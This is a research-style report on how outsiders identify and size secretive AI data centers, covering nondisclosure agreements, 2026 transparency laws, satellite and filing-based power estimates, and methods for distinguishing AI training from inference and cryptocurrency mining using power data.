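| October 30 | Entergy's application to state regulators | Three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, with the customer's name blacked out |
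| November 19 | Axios report | Meta as the company behind Laidley |
| December 4 | Announcement by Meta and the state | Confirmation, and an investment of $10 billion |

The July, summer and October entries come from Power Magazine's *Entergy Louisiana Eyes 2.2 GW of New Gas-Fired Generation*. By the time Entergy applied, outsiders could have known the site, the minimum investment and the scale of the power supply. Floodlight's *Huge gas plant eyed to power mystery $5B Louisiana data center* described all three while the company behind the data center was still unnamed.

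No public record appears to have identified Meta. Axios' *Meta planning big data center in Louisiana* (2024) used state filings and a term sheet to connect Laidley to the site, and Entergy's application to connect the site to the gas plants, but its source for the link between Laidley and Meta was an unnamed person with direct knowledge. An analyst with only the documents could have guessed that the company was one of a few very large technology firms, since hardly anyone else builds at that scale, but could not have shown which one.

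Axios named Meta ten months after the January meeting, about four months after Laidley's request to the parish, and 20 days after Entergy's application. Regulators approved the gas plants nine months after Axios named Meta, so the secrecy ended long before the site could have had its planned power supply.

The early records were less useful for estimating the project's eventual size. Louisiana Economic Development's 2024 announcement, *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, gives the campus as 4 million square feet. Its later announcement, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, gives nearly 10 million square feet and 5 GW of IT capacity, about three times the IT power that the 2024 gas plants would support. Meta may have enlarged its plans, so the difference may have nothing to do with secrecy.

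Attribution can also go out of date, so someone who correctly traced Laidley to Meta in 2024 would have had to redo part of the work. Earthjustice says Laidley now has a new parent, Beignet Investor, which was registered in Delaware on the day regulators approved the plants. It also says private investors own 80% of the company that holds the data center.

### Three shorter cases

Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, kept a project in Boyce, Louisiana, confidential for longer. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) dates the first NDAs, which used the code names Project Lightning and Project Pixel, to December 2024. Residents heard rumors toward the end of 2025. A state-created board approved the deal at a public meeting on April 23, 2026, and the state announced it in May, about 17 months after the first agreements. The first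 phase is to draw 300 MW and could start operating in mid-2027. Earthmovers were still clearing the ground in August 2026, so satellite images taken before the announcement would probably have shown little.

A resident of northwest Louisiana asked the mayor and several state legislators about a rumored project, but all of them had signed NDAs and none would answer. On February 23, 2026, the governor announced that Amazon would build a $12 billion data center with several campuses there (Type Investigations' *A muzzle on elected officials* (2026)).

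xAI's first Memphis site came closest to opening before anyone outside knew about it. Noël, in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, writes that officials signed NDAs, that a shell company took part in the negotiations, and that residents learned of the project only weeks before it began operating. The NDAs probably mattered less than the building. Because xAI used an existing factory, there was no long construction period in which people could notice it.

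### How common the agreements are

The best systematic evidence comes from Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else in the world. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and his student Viktor Newby sent records requests to every locality in the state with a proposed or existing data center. Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one nondisclosure agreement with a data center company (University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*).

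The survey covered the whole state, so sampling error isn't a concern. Michigan Public describes the result as 25 of 31 *projects*, but the survey counted localities. A county with one NDA and twenty data centers counts the same as a county with one of each, so the share of projects with an NDA could be much lower than 81%. The count of localities with NDAs may also be too low if some officials failed to find or disclose an agreement.

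The survey also doesn't measure how often an NDA hides the company. Uphaus's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* describes an early stage of the research, around Fredericksburg, where the agreements often covered a project's size and its energy and water demands, but only sometimes the company's name.

Records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs that elected officials had signed since early 2024. KANW (2026) cautions that some of these concerned industrial projects other than data centers or didn't specify a project, and that it is hard to know how often data center deals nationwide involve NDAs.

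### Why developers want secrecy, and who objects

Developers' most common argument for NDAs is competition. A company usually approaches several towns at once, and Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, says an NDA keeps rival towns from learning which properties the company is considering. Developers also want to protect the names of possible tenants, financing terms and engineering designs (Saxena 2026, *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*). Another obvious motive is to keep land prices down. Meta wanted to buy parcels next to its Louisiana site from a local family, who could have asked for more if they had known the buyer was Meta.

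Wes Cummins, the head of Applied Digital, said in an NPR interview carried by Michigan Public that nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) keep officials from unknowingly breaking insider trading rules. His company's shares trade publicly, so news of a new campus could move the price. He also acknowledged that NDAs feel "sneaky" to people. Susan Bourgeois, who runs Louisiana's economic development agency, said that without NDAs "our work, frankly, just doesn't happen."

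Competition between towns and insider trading rules are good reasons to withhold a company's name until it has chosen and announced a site, but poor reasons to hide water use after the deal is signed. Security might justify withholding a floor plan, but it does little to justify hiding who owns a building that anyone can photograph.

Bourgeois' claim is also too strong. West Feliciana Parish, in the same state, secured a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the land, water and power agreements on its website. This case shows that a large project can go ahead on those terms, though not that every company would accept them.

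Residents mostly object that they find out too late to influence the decision. David Cuillier, who studies freedom of information at the University of Florida, says secrecy gives developers an advantage as they look from place to place for the best deal. In University of Mary Washington's *Bonds weighs in on NDAs and data center secrecy for Arizona Luminaria* (2025), Bonds says officials need to know which company they are dealing with so they can check how it has behaved elsewhere.

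### Pledges and laws in 2026

Under this pressure, several companies said in 2026 that they would give up NDAs. Microsoft said in March that it would stop using them with local governments, and Amazon followed on October 2, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, with an exception for some confidential business information. Google has also announced plans to end or phase them out, according to WSB-TV's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google pledge more transparency on data center* (2026). The station had earlier obtained a Georgia water authority's development agreement with even the company's name blacked out.

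The pledges leave large gaps. Saxena notes that they don't always cover NDAs signed by partners or contractors, and that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin still has two such agreements with a state agency. Novaknown reports that Amazon hasn't said whether it has released governments from NDAs they already signed. A company could also keep its pledge while applying for permits through an unfamiliar LLC.

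Lawmakers in more than a dozen states have introduced bills against data center NDAs, but by late August only Delaware's had cleared a legislature (Miller, 2026, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*). Delaware's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) bars state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that restrict public access to information about data centers of 100 MW or more. WBOC reports that the bill would make such agreements void.

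In other states the results were mixed:

- Florida's legislature removed a ban on government employees signing NDAs after pressure from business groups, the Miami Herald reports. The version that passed lets cities and counties sign them for up to 12 months, according to WUSF (2026).
- North Dakota's Senate rejected a ban in September 2026 (Erickson (2026), in *Bill banning data center & industrial project NDAs falls*). The governor had testified against it alongside industry and development groups, as described by Beach (2026), in *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed*.
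- Utah's bill would have voided the agreements and required governments to publish them (Utah Legislature's *Data Center Non Disclosure Amendments* (2026)). It never left the Senate's rules committee, according to the Better Utah Institute.
- Pennsylvania's governor needed no new law to ban NDAs on data center projects for the agencies he oversees, which he did in August 2026.

Lawsuits have forced the release of individual figures, such as the water records in The Dalles and Racine, but those two cases did not settle what officials may promise to keep secret.

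### How long the secrecy lasts

Meta's name became public about ten months after its first known talks in Louisiana, and Applied Digital's about 17 months after its first NDAs. In Tucson, Arizona, Amazon and a developer negotiated under NDAs for nearly two years, according to Noël. Journalists wrote about these projects partly because they were secretive, so the typical delay is probably shorter.

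Much of that time passed before there was anything to detect. The time between a project's first public trace and the disclosure of its owner's name is more useful to an outside observer. It was about four months for Meta, counting from Laidley's request to the parish, and around five for Applied Digital, counting from the first rumors. Most data centers take much longer to plan and build, so the owner would normally be known well before the servers start running.

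Construction makes a project's existence very hard to hide. Louisiana expected up to 5,000 construction workers at Meta's site, in a parish of 20,000 people. McDonald calls such projects the "worst kept secret ever" because the workers tell the whole town. Satellites can also photograph cleared land despite an NDA, and a familiar building design can suggest the owner even when the deed names only an LLC. The tenant's identity can stay secret for much longer.

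Smaller sites are easier to hide. Epoch AI expects to miss some data centers because they are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and notes that the many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A 20 MW cluster in an old factory might need no rezoning and only a small construction crew, so an LLC and a few NDAs could hide its owner for years. Delaware's ban, which starts at 100 MW, would not apply to it.

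## How investigators combined the evidence, 2024 to 2026

A shell company can hide who is behind a data center, but once the buildings are up, outsiders can usually estimate their size in several ways. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle runs chips for OpenAI, shows how analysts combine such estimates and how seemingly separate sources can turn out to be the same one.

### Six estimates of one building

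The developer Crusoe built eight data center buildings at Abilene. Epoch AI has six estimates of the facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, rather than taking the midpoint of 164.5 MW.

Crusoe's own figures suggest that Epoch AI's figure of 147 MW per building is plausible. The company's *Impact Report 2024* gives 206 MW for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight. If both were facility power, each of the six later buildings would need about 166 MW, 60% more than each of the first two. The figures are easier to reconcile if 206 MW is IT power and 1.2 GW is facility power. Epoch AI's figure then implies a peak PUE of 1.43, which is plausible for air-cooled chillers in a Texas summer.

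Similar results come from other publicly available numbers in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, an Oracle earnings call covered in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*, and a SpaceX filing cited in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Evidence | Calculation | Power per building | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 206 ÷ 2 | 103 MW (IT) | Crusoe |
| Six finished buildings | 618 ÷ 6 | 103 MW (IT) | Oracle |
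| Number of chips | 50,000 × 1.91 kW × 1.14 | 109 MW (IT) | Chip count from Crusoe, server power per chip from SpaceX |
| Whole campus | 1,200 ÷ 8 | 150 MW (facility) | Crusoe |
| Two substations | (200 + 1,000) ÷ 8 | 150 MW (facility) | Construction contractor |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Oracle's total is exactly six times Crusoe's figure, so Oracle may just be repeating the design capacity. Engineers presumably sized the substations for the campus Crusoe planned. SpaceX's figure confirms that 50,000 of these chips need roughly 100 MW, but it doesn't show that each building holds that many.

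Oracle's chip deliveries are a better check. Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the summer of 2026, 1.9 times as many as in the spring, for a total of about 200,000 over the two quarters. By Epoch AI's timeline, four buildings opened during or shortly after those quarters, so each received about 50,000 GPUs on average. The most independent evidence is the number of chillers in satellite images, because it doesn't depend on anything Crusoe or Oracle says.

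A simple formula shows how much shared origins matter. Suppose that n estimates are equally accurate and that their errors have an average correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging them is then only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Six estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones. The narrow range of estimates for Abilene is good evidence of what Crusoe designed, but it would be much less convincing without the data on the chillers and the deliveries.

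### Judging when a building opens

Analysts have had more trouble telling when each building at Abilene opened. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete in a March 2026 image. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counted four buildings as operational, with a combined 0.6 GW. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which covers only the first two. Epoch AI now dates Buildings 3 and 4 to late May, so its April figure was about twice the real capacity. In the March image, fewer cars were parked beside the new buildings than beside the first two, a hint that the new ones were not yet operating.

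The sources still disagreed in June. The Next Web reports that Oracle said it had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity, while Epoch AI's timeline shows half of it operating by then. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy and data center projects, cites a Crusoe press release in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* as evidence that Buildings 3 and 4 weren't online yet.

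Oracle's delivery figures probably explain the disagreement. If the first two buildings held 100,000 chips, the roughly 69,000 that arrived in the spring brought the total to about 169,000, or 42% of the 400,000 planned. Buildings 3 and 4 would then have been about 70% full, which one analyst could reasonably call operational and another unfinished.

Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings opened on November 1, because in March Building 8 looked roughly as Building 3 had seven months before it opened. This assumes that Building 3 opened in April. With Epoch AI's later date of May 23, the same reasoning gives late November. A quarter of the 824 MW that Epoch AI lists for Abilene therefore depends on a comparison of photographs, with no company statement to confirm it.

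Even a correct opening date doesn't show that a site has run steadily since. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that problems with power and cooling equipment took Abilene offline for days at a time in its first winter. Counting chillers would not have revealed those outages.

### Testing a developer's statements in Ajman

Investigators can also use images to check what companies say, as the Federation of American Scientists did with three of Khazna's statements about its 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates.

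Khazna accurately reported in its first statement, on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free satellite image with 10 m resolution from the day before shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a road.

The second was the April 2025 announcement that the steel structures were complete, made 18 days after an image showed unfinished foundations. Fast work in those 18 days can't explain the difference, because images from late May and June still show the foundations under construction, and the metal framework was only nearing completion in August.

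Khazna may have used "steel structures" to mean steel that had been made but not yet put up. The images are strong evidence that the building was less advanced than most readers would have thought, but weaker evidence that the statement was false.

Khazna originally promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, but it missed that date by any definition of "open", since the roof was still unfinished that November. An analyst who instead applied the usual 18 to 30 months would have expected completion between April 2026 and April 2027. Khazna's revised date for the first phase, December 2026, falls within that range.

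### How the forecasts for 2026 turned out

Independent forecasts can also be too optimistic. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) predicted that five sites would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026.

| Site | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January | March, according to Cleanview |
| Colossus 2 | February | Between early April and mid-June |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March (borderline) | Not by late November |
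| Prometheus | May | Probably not by late November |
| Abilene | July | November, if the last two buildings opened as estimated |

The facility power figures for Atlanta and Prometheus are calculated from their IT power in late November, which was 636 MW for Atlanta and 676 MW for Prometheus. Epoch AI estimates that facility power is 20 to 50% higher than IT power, which gives 763 to 954 MW for Atlanta and 811 to 1,014 MW for Prometheus.

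All five forecasts were too early. For Abilene, Epoch AI may have relied on the developer's optimistic schedule, since its July date matches the mid-2026 schedule published by Husch Blackwell, the law firm of the developer, Crusoe. For Prometheus, the starting estimate was probably too high. In late 2025, 404 Media quoted Epoch AI's figure of 691 MW for the site, but Epoch AI's later data show only 92,000 H100-equivalents there that October and 410,000 in January. At the site's latest ratio of computing to power, those would need about 80 and 360 MW of IT power.

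Forecasts of size were more accurate. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents, and its estimate for late November was 1.475 million.

Colossus 2 also provided one of the best tests of an image-based estimate. In January 2026, Elon Musk claimed that the site had reached 1 GW. Tom's Hardware reported that Epoch AI had found only about 350 MW of cooling capacity and had moved its forecast for 1 GW to May. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, later told investors that the site's first cluster had about 210 MW of computing power. Epoch AI now lists 239 MW of IT power for that January, so it was right to doubt Musk's claim.

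### Who investigates, and why

Epoch AI is a nonprofit that also sells custom research and advice. Its researcher Jean-Stanislas Denain told 404 Media that insiders have proprietary data that many others lack.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells access to a model of 5,000 facilities, about 50 times as many as Epoch AI covers. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* (2026), the firm uses property records, permits, records requests and software that examines satellite images. It also reads suppliers' accounts, and used disclosures by Solaris, which rents out gas turbines, to work out that about 400 MW of Solaris's 600 MW fleet was serving xAI. SemiAnalysis has a strong reason to be accurate because customers pay for the model, but outsiders can't check most of it.

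The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI rankings can differ without either being wrong, because SemiAnalysis counts campuses with fast links between them as one supercomputer and Epoch AI generally doesn't. In early 2026 SemiAnalysis put Google's clusters around Omaha and Columbus at the top and New Carlisle fourth, while Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first to reach 1 GW.

The Federation of American Scientists used largely free images to examine whether imagery could help verify agreements on AI. Its report isn't a fully independent check on Epoch AI, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis and took the power range for the first Colossus site from Epoch AI's calculations. The Ajman study is more useful as independent evidence.

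Unlike image analysts, newspapers have employees who will talk to them. The Information's account of the outages at Abilene, for example, cites an OpenAI engineer. Residents' groups know the area and will pay for evidence that nobody else is collecting, as when opponents of xAI's turbines commissioned a flight over Memphis. These groups also have a reason to present a project in the worst light, which matters little for a photograph in which anyone can count the turbines, but more for a claim about health or motives.

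### What the missing half may contain

Epoch AI's database began in November 2025, covering 13 American sites and about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity. Its *Largest AI Data Center* puts coverage at 26% by the end of March 2026, and its *AI data centers* puts it at 44%, across 86 sites, in September. Estimated coverage for December 3 is 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%.

The growth since November 2025 is real, but the interval is too wide for the rise from 44 to 46% to mean much. Epoch AI has to estimate both parts of the fraction, the capacity of the sites it knows and the total number of chips in the world.

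Much of the remainder is probably ordinary, including the older and smaller sites that Epoch AI leaves out or misses. Coverage is also thin abroad. Only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, are in China, though China has received about a tenth of the computing capacity added since 2022. Epoch AI also thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to developing and running the most advanced models, so many of the missing chips may be doing more routine work for businesses.

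This evidence doesn't rule out a secret cluster. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 54% of even that older total is nearly 11 million, enough for more than a hundred clusters of 100,000 H100s.

### Owners and tenants

Investigators are least able to determine who uses the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, xAI's original site in Memphis (Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026)). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. An image from mid-June shows some new solar panels nearby but no major changes to the data center since February. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic started using the site by June 1, because Anthropic had said it would get access within the month.

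The same announcement suggests that outsiders had estimated the site's capacity well. Anthropic put it at more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. Epoch AI had estimated 340 MW, and the GPU counts in earlier reports added up to 230,000. Anthropic also said the capacity would serve subscribers to its Claude models (Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*), which suggests that a site xAI had built to train its own models would be used for inference.

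A change of tenant can also make old data misleading. Epoch AI's list of record-setting sites shows Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1 in September 2024, 20 months before the deal, apparently because it applies the current user to every date. Anyone using the list to work out where Anthropic trained its earlier models would get the wrong answer.

Other sites have several users or no known ones. Epoch AI names three for Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor) but doesn't give their shares. In its June 2026 data, it lists no chip owner or user for DayOne's Nusajaya site in Malaysia, which it estimated to be about as large as Colossus 1. It can also be unclear how a single company divides its computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, uses between 1 and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. The range is wide because outsiders don't know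 how much Google keeps for cloud customers and its other products.

Companies sometimes disclose what outsiders couldn't have found out. On Oracle's September 2026 earnings call, co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said that OpenAI had trained its GPT-6 Astra model at Abilene. He didn't give the dates or the number of chips. Oracle had delivered six buildings by then, so the run could have used any number up to about 300,000.

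## Telling training from inference, cryptocurrency mining and other loads

Without a disclosure like Oracle's about GPT-6 Astra, an observer who suspects training has to rule out other uses of the site's electricity. Images, records and hourly load data are often enough to rule out cryptocurrency mining and heavy industry. Telling training from inference is much harder and usually requires a fast power meter at the site.

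### Data centers, mines and smelters

The table compares four kinds of site that can draw 100 MW or more around the clock. Most of the entries for data centers and mines come from *Large Loads* (Meier, Wright and colleagues, 2026), a report for grid engineers.

| | Ordinary cloud site | AI site | Cryptocurrency mine | Aluminum smelter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Large halls | Large halls with more cooling for their floor area | Warehouses or rows of containers | Very long halls with ore storage |
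| Backup power | Generators and batteries | Usually some, not always for the full load | Usually none | Sometimes its own power plant |
| Load over a day | Steady, or higher when users are awake | Depends on the work | Flat until power becomes expensive | Flat |
| Response to high prices | Little | Little so far | Shuts down within minutes | Can cut back for a few hours |

A smelter is easy to recognize in images because it takes in ore and ships out metal. A cryptocurrency mine looks more like a data center, but it usually lacks backup generators because miners keep their costs as low as possible and lose only the income they would have earned during a power cut. Rows of generators are therefore good evidence that a site is not a mine. Their absence is weaker evidence that it is one, since a site built for training can also do without full backup.

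Backup power also makes data centers and cryptocurrency mines respond differently to a grid disturbance. A data center that switches to its generators usually stays on them for at least 20 to 30 minutes, and its chips keep running. A mine stops, and can typically return to normal within 20 minutes. The power measured at the utility's meter drops in both cases, but only the data center keeps giving off heat.

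The load factor, which is average power divided by maximum power, is a poor way to tell AI data centers from cryptocurrency mines. Epoch AI estimates it at 60 to 80% for AI data centers, and the US Energy Information Administration assumes about 80% for mines. *Characterizing Large Loads* (Fitzmaurice, Tacke and colleagues, 2025) classifies large loads by variability and flexibility as well as size, because facilities with similar average use can vary in very different ways from moment to moment. Texas RE's *Large Loads Reliability Guideline* notes that the power draw of new large loads, including data centers and mines, can change quickly, drop suddenly or oscillate, often unlike that of a large industrial complex.

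### How mines respond to electricity prices

The most useful difference between a mine and an AI site is the price at which it pays to switch off. Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives enough figures to estimate that price for a mine. The Bitcoin network awards 3.125 new bitcoins about every ten minutes. At the March 2026 price of about $71,000, all miners together earned $1.33 million an hour. The network was performing between 840 and 1,600 quintillion calculations a second, and one megawatt of efficient 2025 mining machines performs about 0.048 quintillion. A megawatt-hour of mining therefore earned between:

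0.048 ÷ 1,600 × $1.33 million ≈ $40

0.048 ÷ 840 × $1.33 million ≈ $76

This excludes transaction fees and the power used for cooling. A miner paying the market price would lose money whenever electricity cost more than that. An AI site earns far more from the same electricity. If 100,000 H100s rent for $2 an hour each and the site draws 174 MW, the chips bring in about $1,150 per megawatt-hour, so the operator has little reason to stop when power briefly costs $200 per megawatt-hour.

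An analyst with a site's hourly power readings could compare them with wholesale electricity prices. A load that repeatedly collapses when prices are highest is probably a mine. Meier and colleagues report that mines can go from 1% to 100% of full load in 20 seconds to 20 minutes, so hourly data should catch most of these changes. A steady load is weaker evidence against mining, especially if prices stayed low throughout.

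This evidence may also become less reliable. In a field test in Phoenix, the startup Emerald AI, Nvidia and their partners reduced an AI cluster's power use on request by using software to pause jobs and slow chips. Grid operators increasingly want large data centers to be able to do this, and training is easier to interrupt than a service with waiting customers.

### Known mines and converted mines

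EIA's *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024) counts 137 American mines, but its data on them are incomplete. The combined capacity of 10,275 MW covers only 101 mines, an average of about 100 MW each, and the agency had both a location and a capacity for just 52. It compiled the list from company reports, trade publications, news articles and miners' answers to members of Congress.

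The count dates from early 2024, and the Congressional Research Service still relied on it in April 2026. An investigator searching for AI data centers could use the list to rule out some mines, but not those that opened later. In Texas, at least, a new large load is now much more likely to be a data center than a mine. In 2025, data centers made up about 73% of the large-load capacity requested there and mines about 9%, though developers will never build much of that capacity.

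A site's power supply is weak evidence of its purpose, as Rockdale, Texas, shows. EIA reports that two large cryptocurrency mines there stand on the site of a former aluminum smelter and that each could need up to 500 MW. *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a 3.5 m resolution thermal image of one of them, which shows heat from cooling systems, transformers and electrical yards. The image is reasonable evidence that equipment was running, but 100 MW of AI chips would give off the same heat as 100 MW of mining machines. Several images taken at different electricity prices would be more informative, because a mine's heat should fade when prices are high.

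Owners can convert a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center. Galaxy has been converting Helios, a former bitcoin mine in West Texas, to host chips for CoreWeave. Modern mining machines contain chips designed for a single kind of calculation, so the owner has to replace all the machines. AI servers also need stronger cooling, faster networks and usually some backup power. The owner keeps the land, the substation and the grid connection, which makes conversion attractive when a new connection takes years.

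New chillers, generators and permanent halls are the best outside evidence that a cryptocurrency mine has been converted to AI use. If hourly data are available, another clue is that the load stops falling when electricity prices rise. Utility files and old databases may still list the site as a mine, so a search that excluded every known mine would miss it.

### Daily patterns and internet traffic

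Once an observer knows that a site holds AI chips, the daily pattern of its power use can give some evidence that the chips are serving customers. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, found that the load of data centers used for cloud computing follows the daily pattern of overall demand, while data centers used for storage have a flatter load. A chatbot with most of its users in one region should be busier in the daytime, whereas a training run continues all night. However, a service with users around the world has a flatter load, and operators can fill quiet hours with experiments.

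Internet traffic is another weak sign of inference. A site that serves customers has to receive their requests and return answers, but text takes up very little data. Suppose that each of 100,000 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second and that a token takes 4 bytes:

100,000 × 1,000 × 4 bytes = 400 MB per second, or 3.2 Gbit per second

A single 400 Gbit/s optical link could carry more than 100 times that much traffic. Formatting the answers for delivery adds to the total, and generating images or video adds far more.

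Heavy traffic between a data center and customers would be some evidence of inference. Its absence would not be good evidence of training, because chips can also process large batches of requests with no customer waiting. Training also requires outside traffic when a developer brings in data or copies checkpoints elsewhere. Outsiders usually can't measure traffic on private fiber, and the internet address a customer's request reaches doesn't show where the chips are, because the request may go through a gateway in another city.

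### The rhythm of synchronized training

Closer to the chips, the best-studied sign of training is the iteration cadence, the regular rhythm of computing and then exchanging results. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates cadences of 0.5 to 1.5 cycles a second (Hz). Computing takes 55 to 80% of each simulated iteration, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange.

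The rhythm survives at the scale of a building because the chips wait for one another. If 1,000 servers rise and fall together by 30%, their total power does too. Inference servers mostly handle different requests and peak at different times. If each of 1,000 independent servers fluctuates by 40%, their total fluctuates by only:

40% ÷ √1,000 ≈ 1.3%

Measurements by Vercellino and colleagues fit this explanation. They fine-tuned a language model on between 8 and 64 H100s, recording power ten times a second, and found that the variability of the power draw grew in proportion to the number of servers. If the servers had been independent, it would have grown only with the square root of that number. Some of the variation comes from start-up and slower pauses rather than the iteration cadence, and 64 chips is a small test. They also cite measurements from cloud data centers in which training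 left only about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, because the servers peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

Averaging destroys the signal quickly. If a meter reports the average power over τ seconds, the share of a fluctuation at frequency f that remains is:

remaining share = |sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|

| Averaging time | Share of a swing near 1 Hz that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 98% |
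| 0.5 seconds | 64% |
| 1 second | Close to 0% |
| 15 minutes | At most about 0.04% |
| 1 hour | At most about 0.01% |

A 30% drop in server power at the 100,000-chip cluster is about 38 MW. Averaging over 15 minutes would reduce that swing to at most about 13 kW, at a site that draws well over 100 MW. Readings taken every 15 minutes also can't show the shape of any cycle shorter than half an hour, so better software can't recover the cadence from a utility's ordinary billing data.

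Longer interruptions can still show up in 15-minute average power readings. Meier and colleagues state that one failed machine can stop a whole training job, that the active load can fall by 30 to 50%, and that this can happen tens of times a day. A five-minute stop that cut power by 40% would lower the 15-minute average by about 13%. Repeated drops of this kind would suggest that many chips were working on one job, but they would be weak evidence of training because cooling faults and grid disturbances can also cause sudden drops.

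### Following a rhythm that drifts

The cadence of a training run changes, so even a meter fast enough to record it doesn't solve the whole problem. Every iteration waits for the slowest chip, so an overheated processor or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds or hours. A test that looks for one fixed frequency then loses the signal.

Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave research that can follow a moving frequency:

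1. Record the site's power for five minutes and cut the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure the strength of the fluctuations at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Give each frequency a contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that piece.
4. Choose one frequency in each piece so that the resulting path has the highest possible score.

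The score rewards strong frequencies and penalizes jumps:

score = (sum of contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps along the path) ÷ 36

One step is 0.0625 Hz, the distance between neighboring frequencies. There are about 10^49 possible paths, but a standard technique called the Viterbi algorithm finds the best one without trying them all.

Suppose a cadence is five times as strong as the median and moves by one step in every second piece. Its contrast is ln 5, or 1.6, and the jumps subtract about 0.5, so it scores about 1.1, above the simulations' detection threshold of about 0.91. Inference also produces strong fluctuations, but at scattered frequencies, and a path that jumps between them loses too many points to reach the threshold. One simulated recording of inference scored 0.73.

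When distinguishing training from a site that mainly ran inference, the method detected every training run at small drifts and 96% at the largest drift tested, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% of runs with no drift but only 23% at a moderate drift, where the new method still detected every run. To perform this well, the new method needed a meter that took at least two readings a second and averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%.

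All of these results come from simulated power data. The simulated training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build the inference simulation themselves and haven't checked it against recordings from real sites. They deliberately made inference hard to distinguish from training by treating it as one large fluctuating service instead of many independent ones. Even so, the real false-alarm rate could be quite different from 1%. With 200 simulated recordings of each kind, the threshold for a 1% rate depends on the two or three highest-scoring non-training recordings.

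The frequencies that the method searches are also too high for some large synchronized runs, so the reported detection rate doesn't apply to all such runs. Measured iterations of large runs last from about a second to tens of seconds, and a ten-second iteration repeats at 0.1 Hz, well below the method's range. Searching lower frequencies would require longer recording segments.

A 1% false-alarm rate also means that a continuously monitored innocent site would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tested a rule that combines a whole day's evidence. It raised false alarms in 3 of 2,000 simulated innocent days.

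### Measurements on real chips

Two other studies used real hardware but observed it from much closer. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a magnetic probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. A classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were not in its training data.

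The clearest sign of training in the data was a brief dip in the chip's power during the step that updates the model's parameters, which depends more on memory than on calculation. Most of the useful information lay below 20,000 Hz, far slower than the probe can record but thousands of times faster than the cadence at a site's main meter. This is strong evidence that one chip's power differs between training and inference, but it doesn't show that anyone could recover the same detail once the power of thousands of chips has mixed in a building's supply.

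Every training recording also contained at least one complete update. In a large run with iterations longer than five seconds, some recordings would contain no complete update, but longer recordings would fix that.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and data traffic. They made 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, with up to eight GPUs at a time. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads, including inference, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining, with 98.2% accuracy. An observer with this much access can therefore rule out mining without much difficulty.

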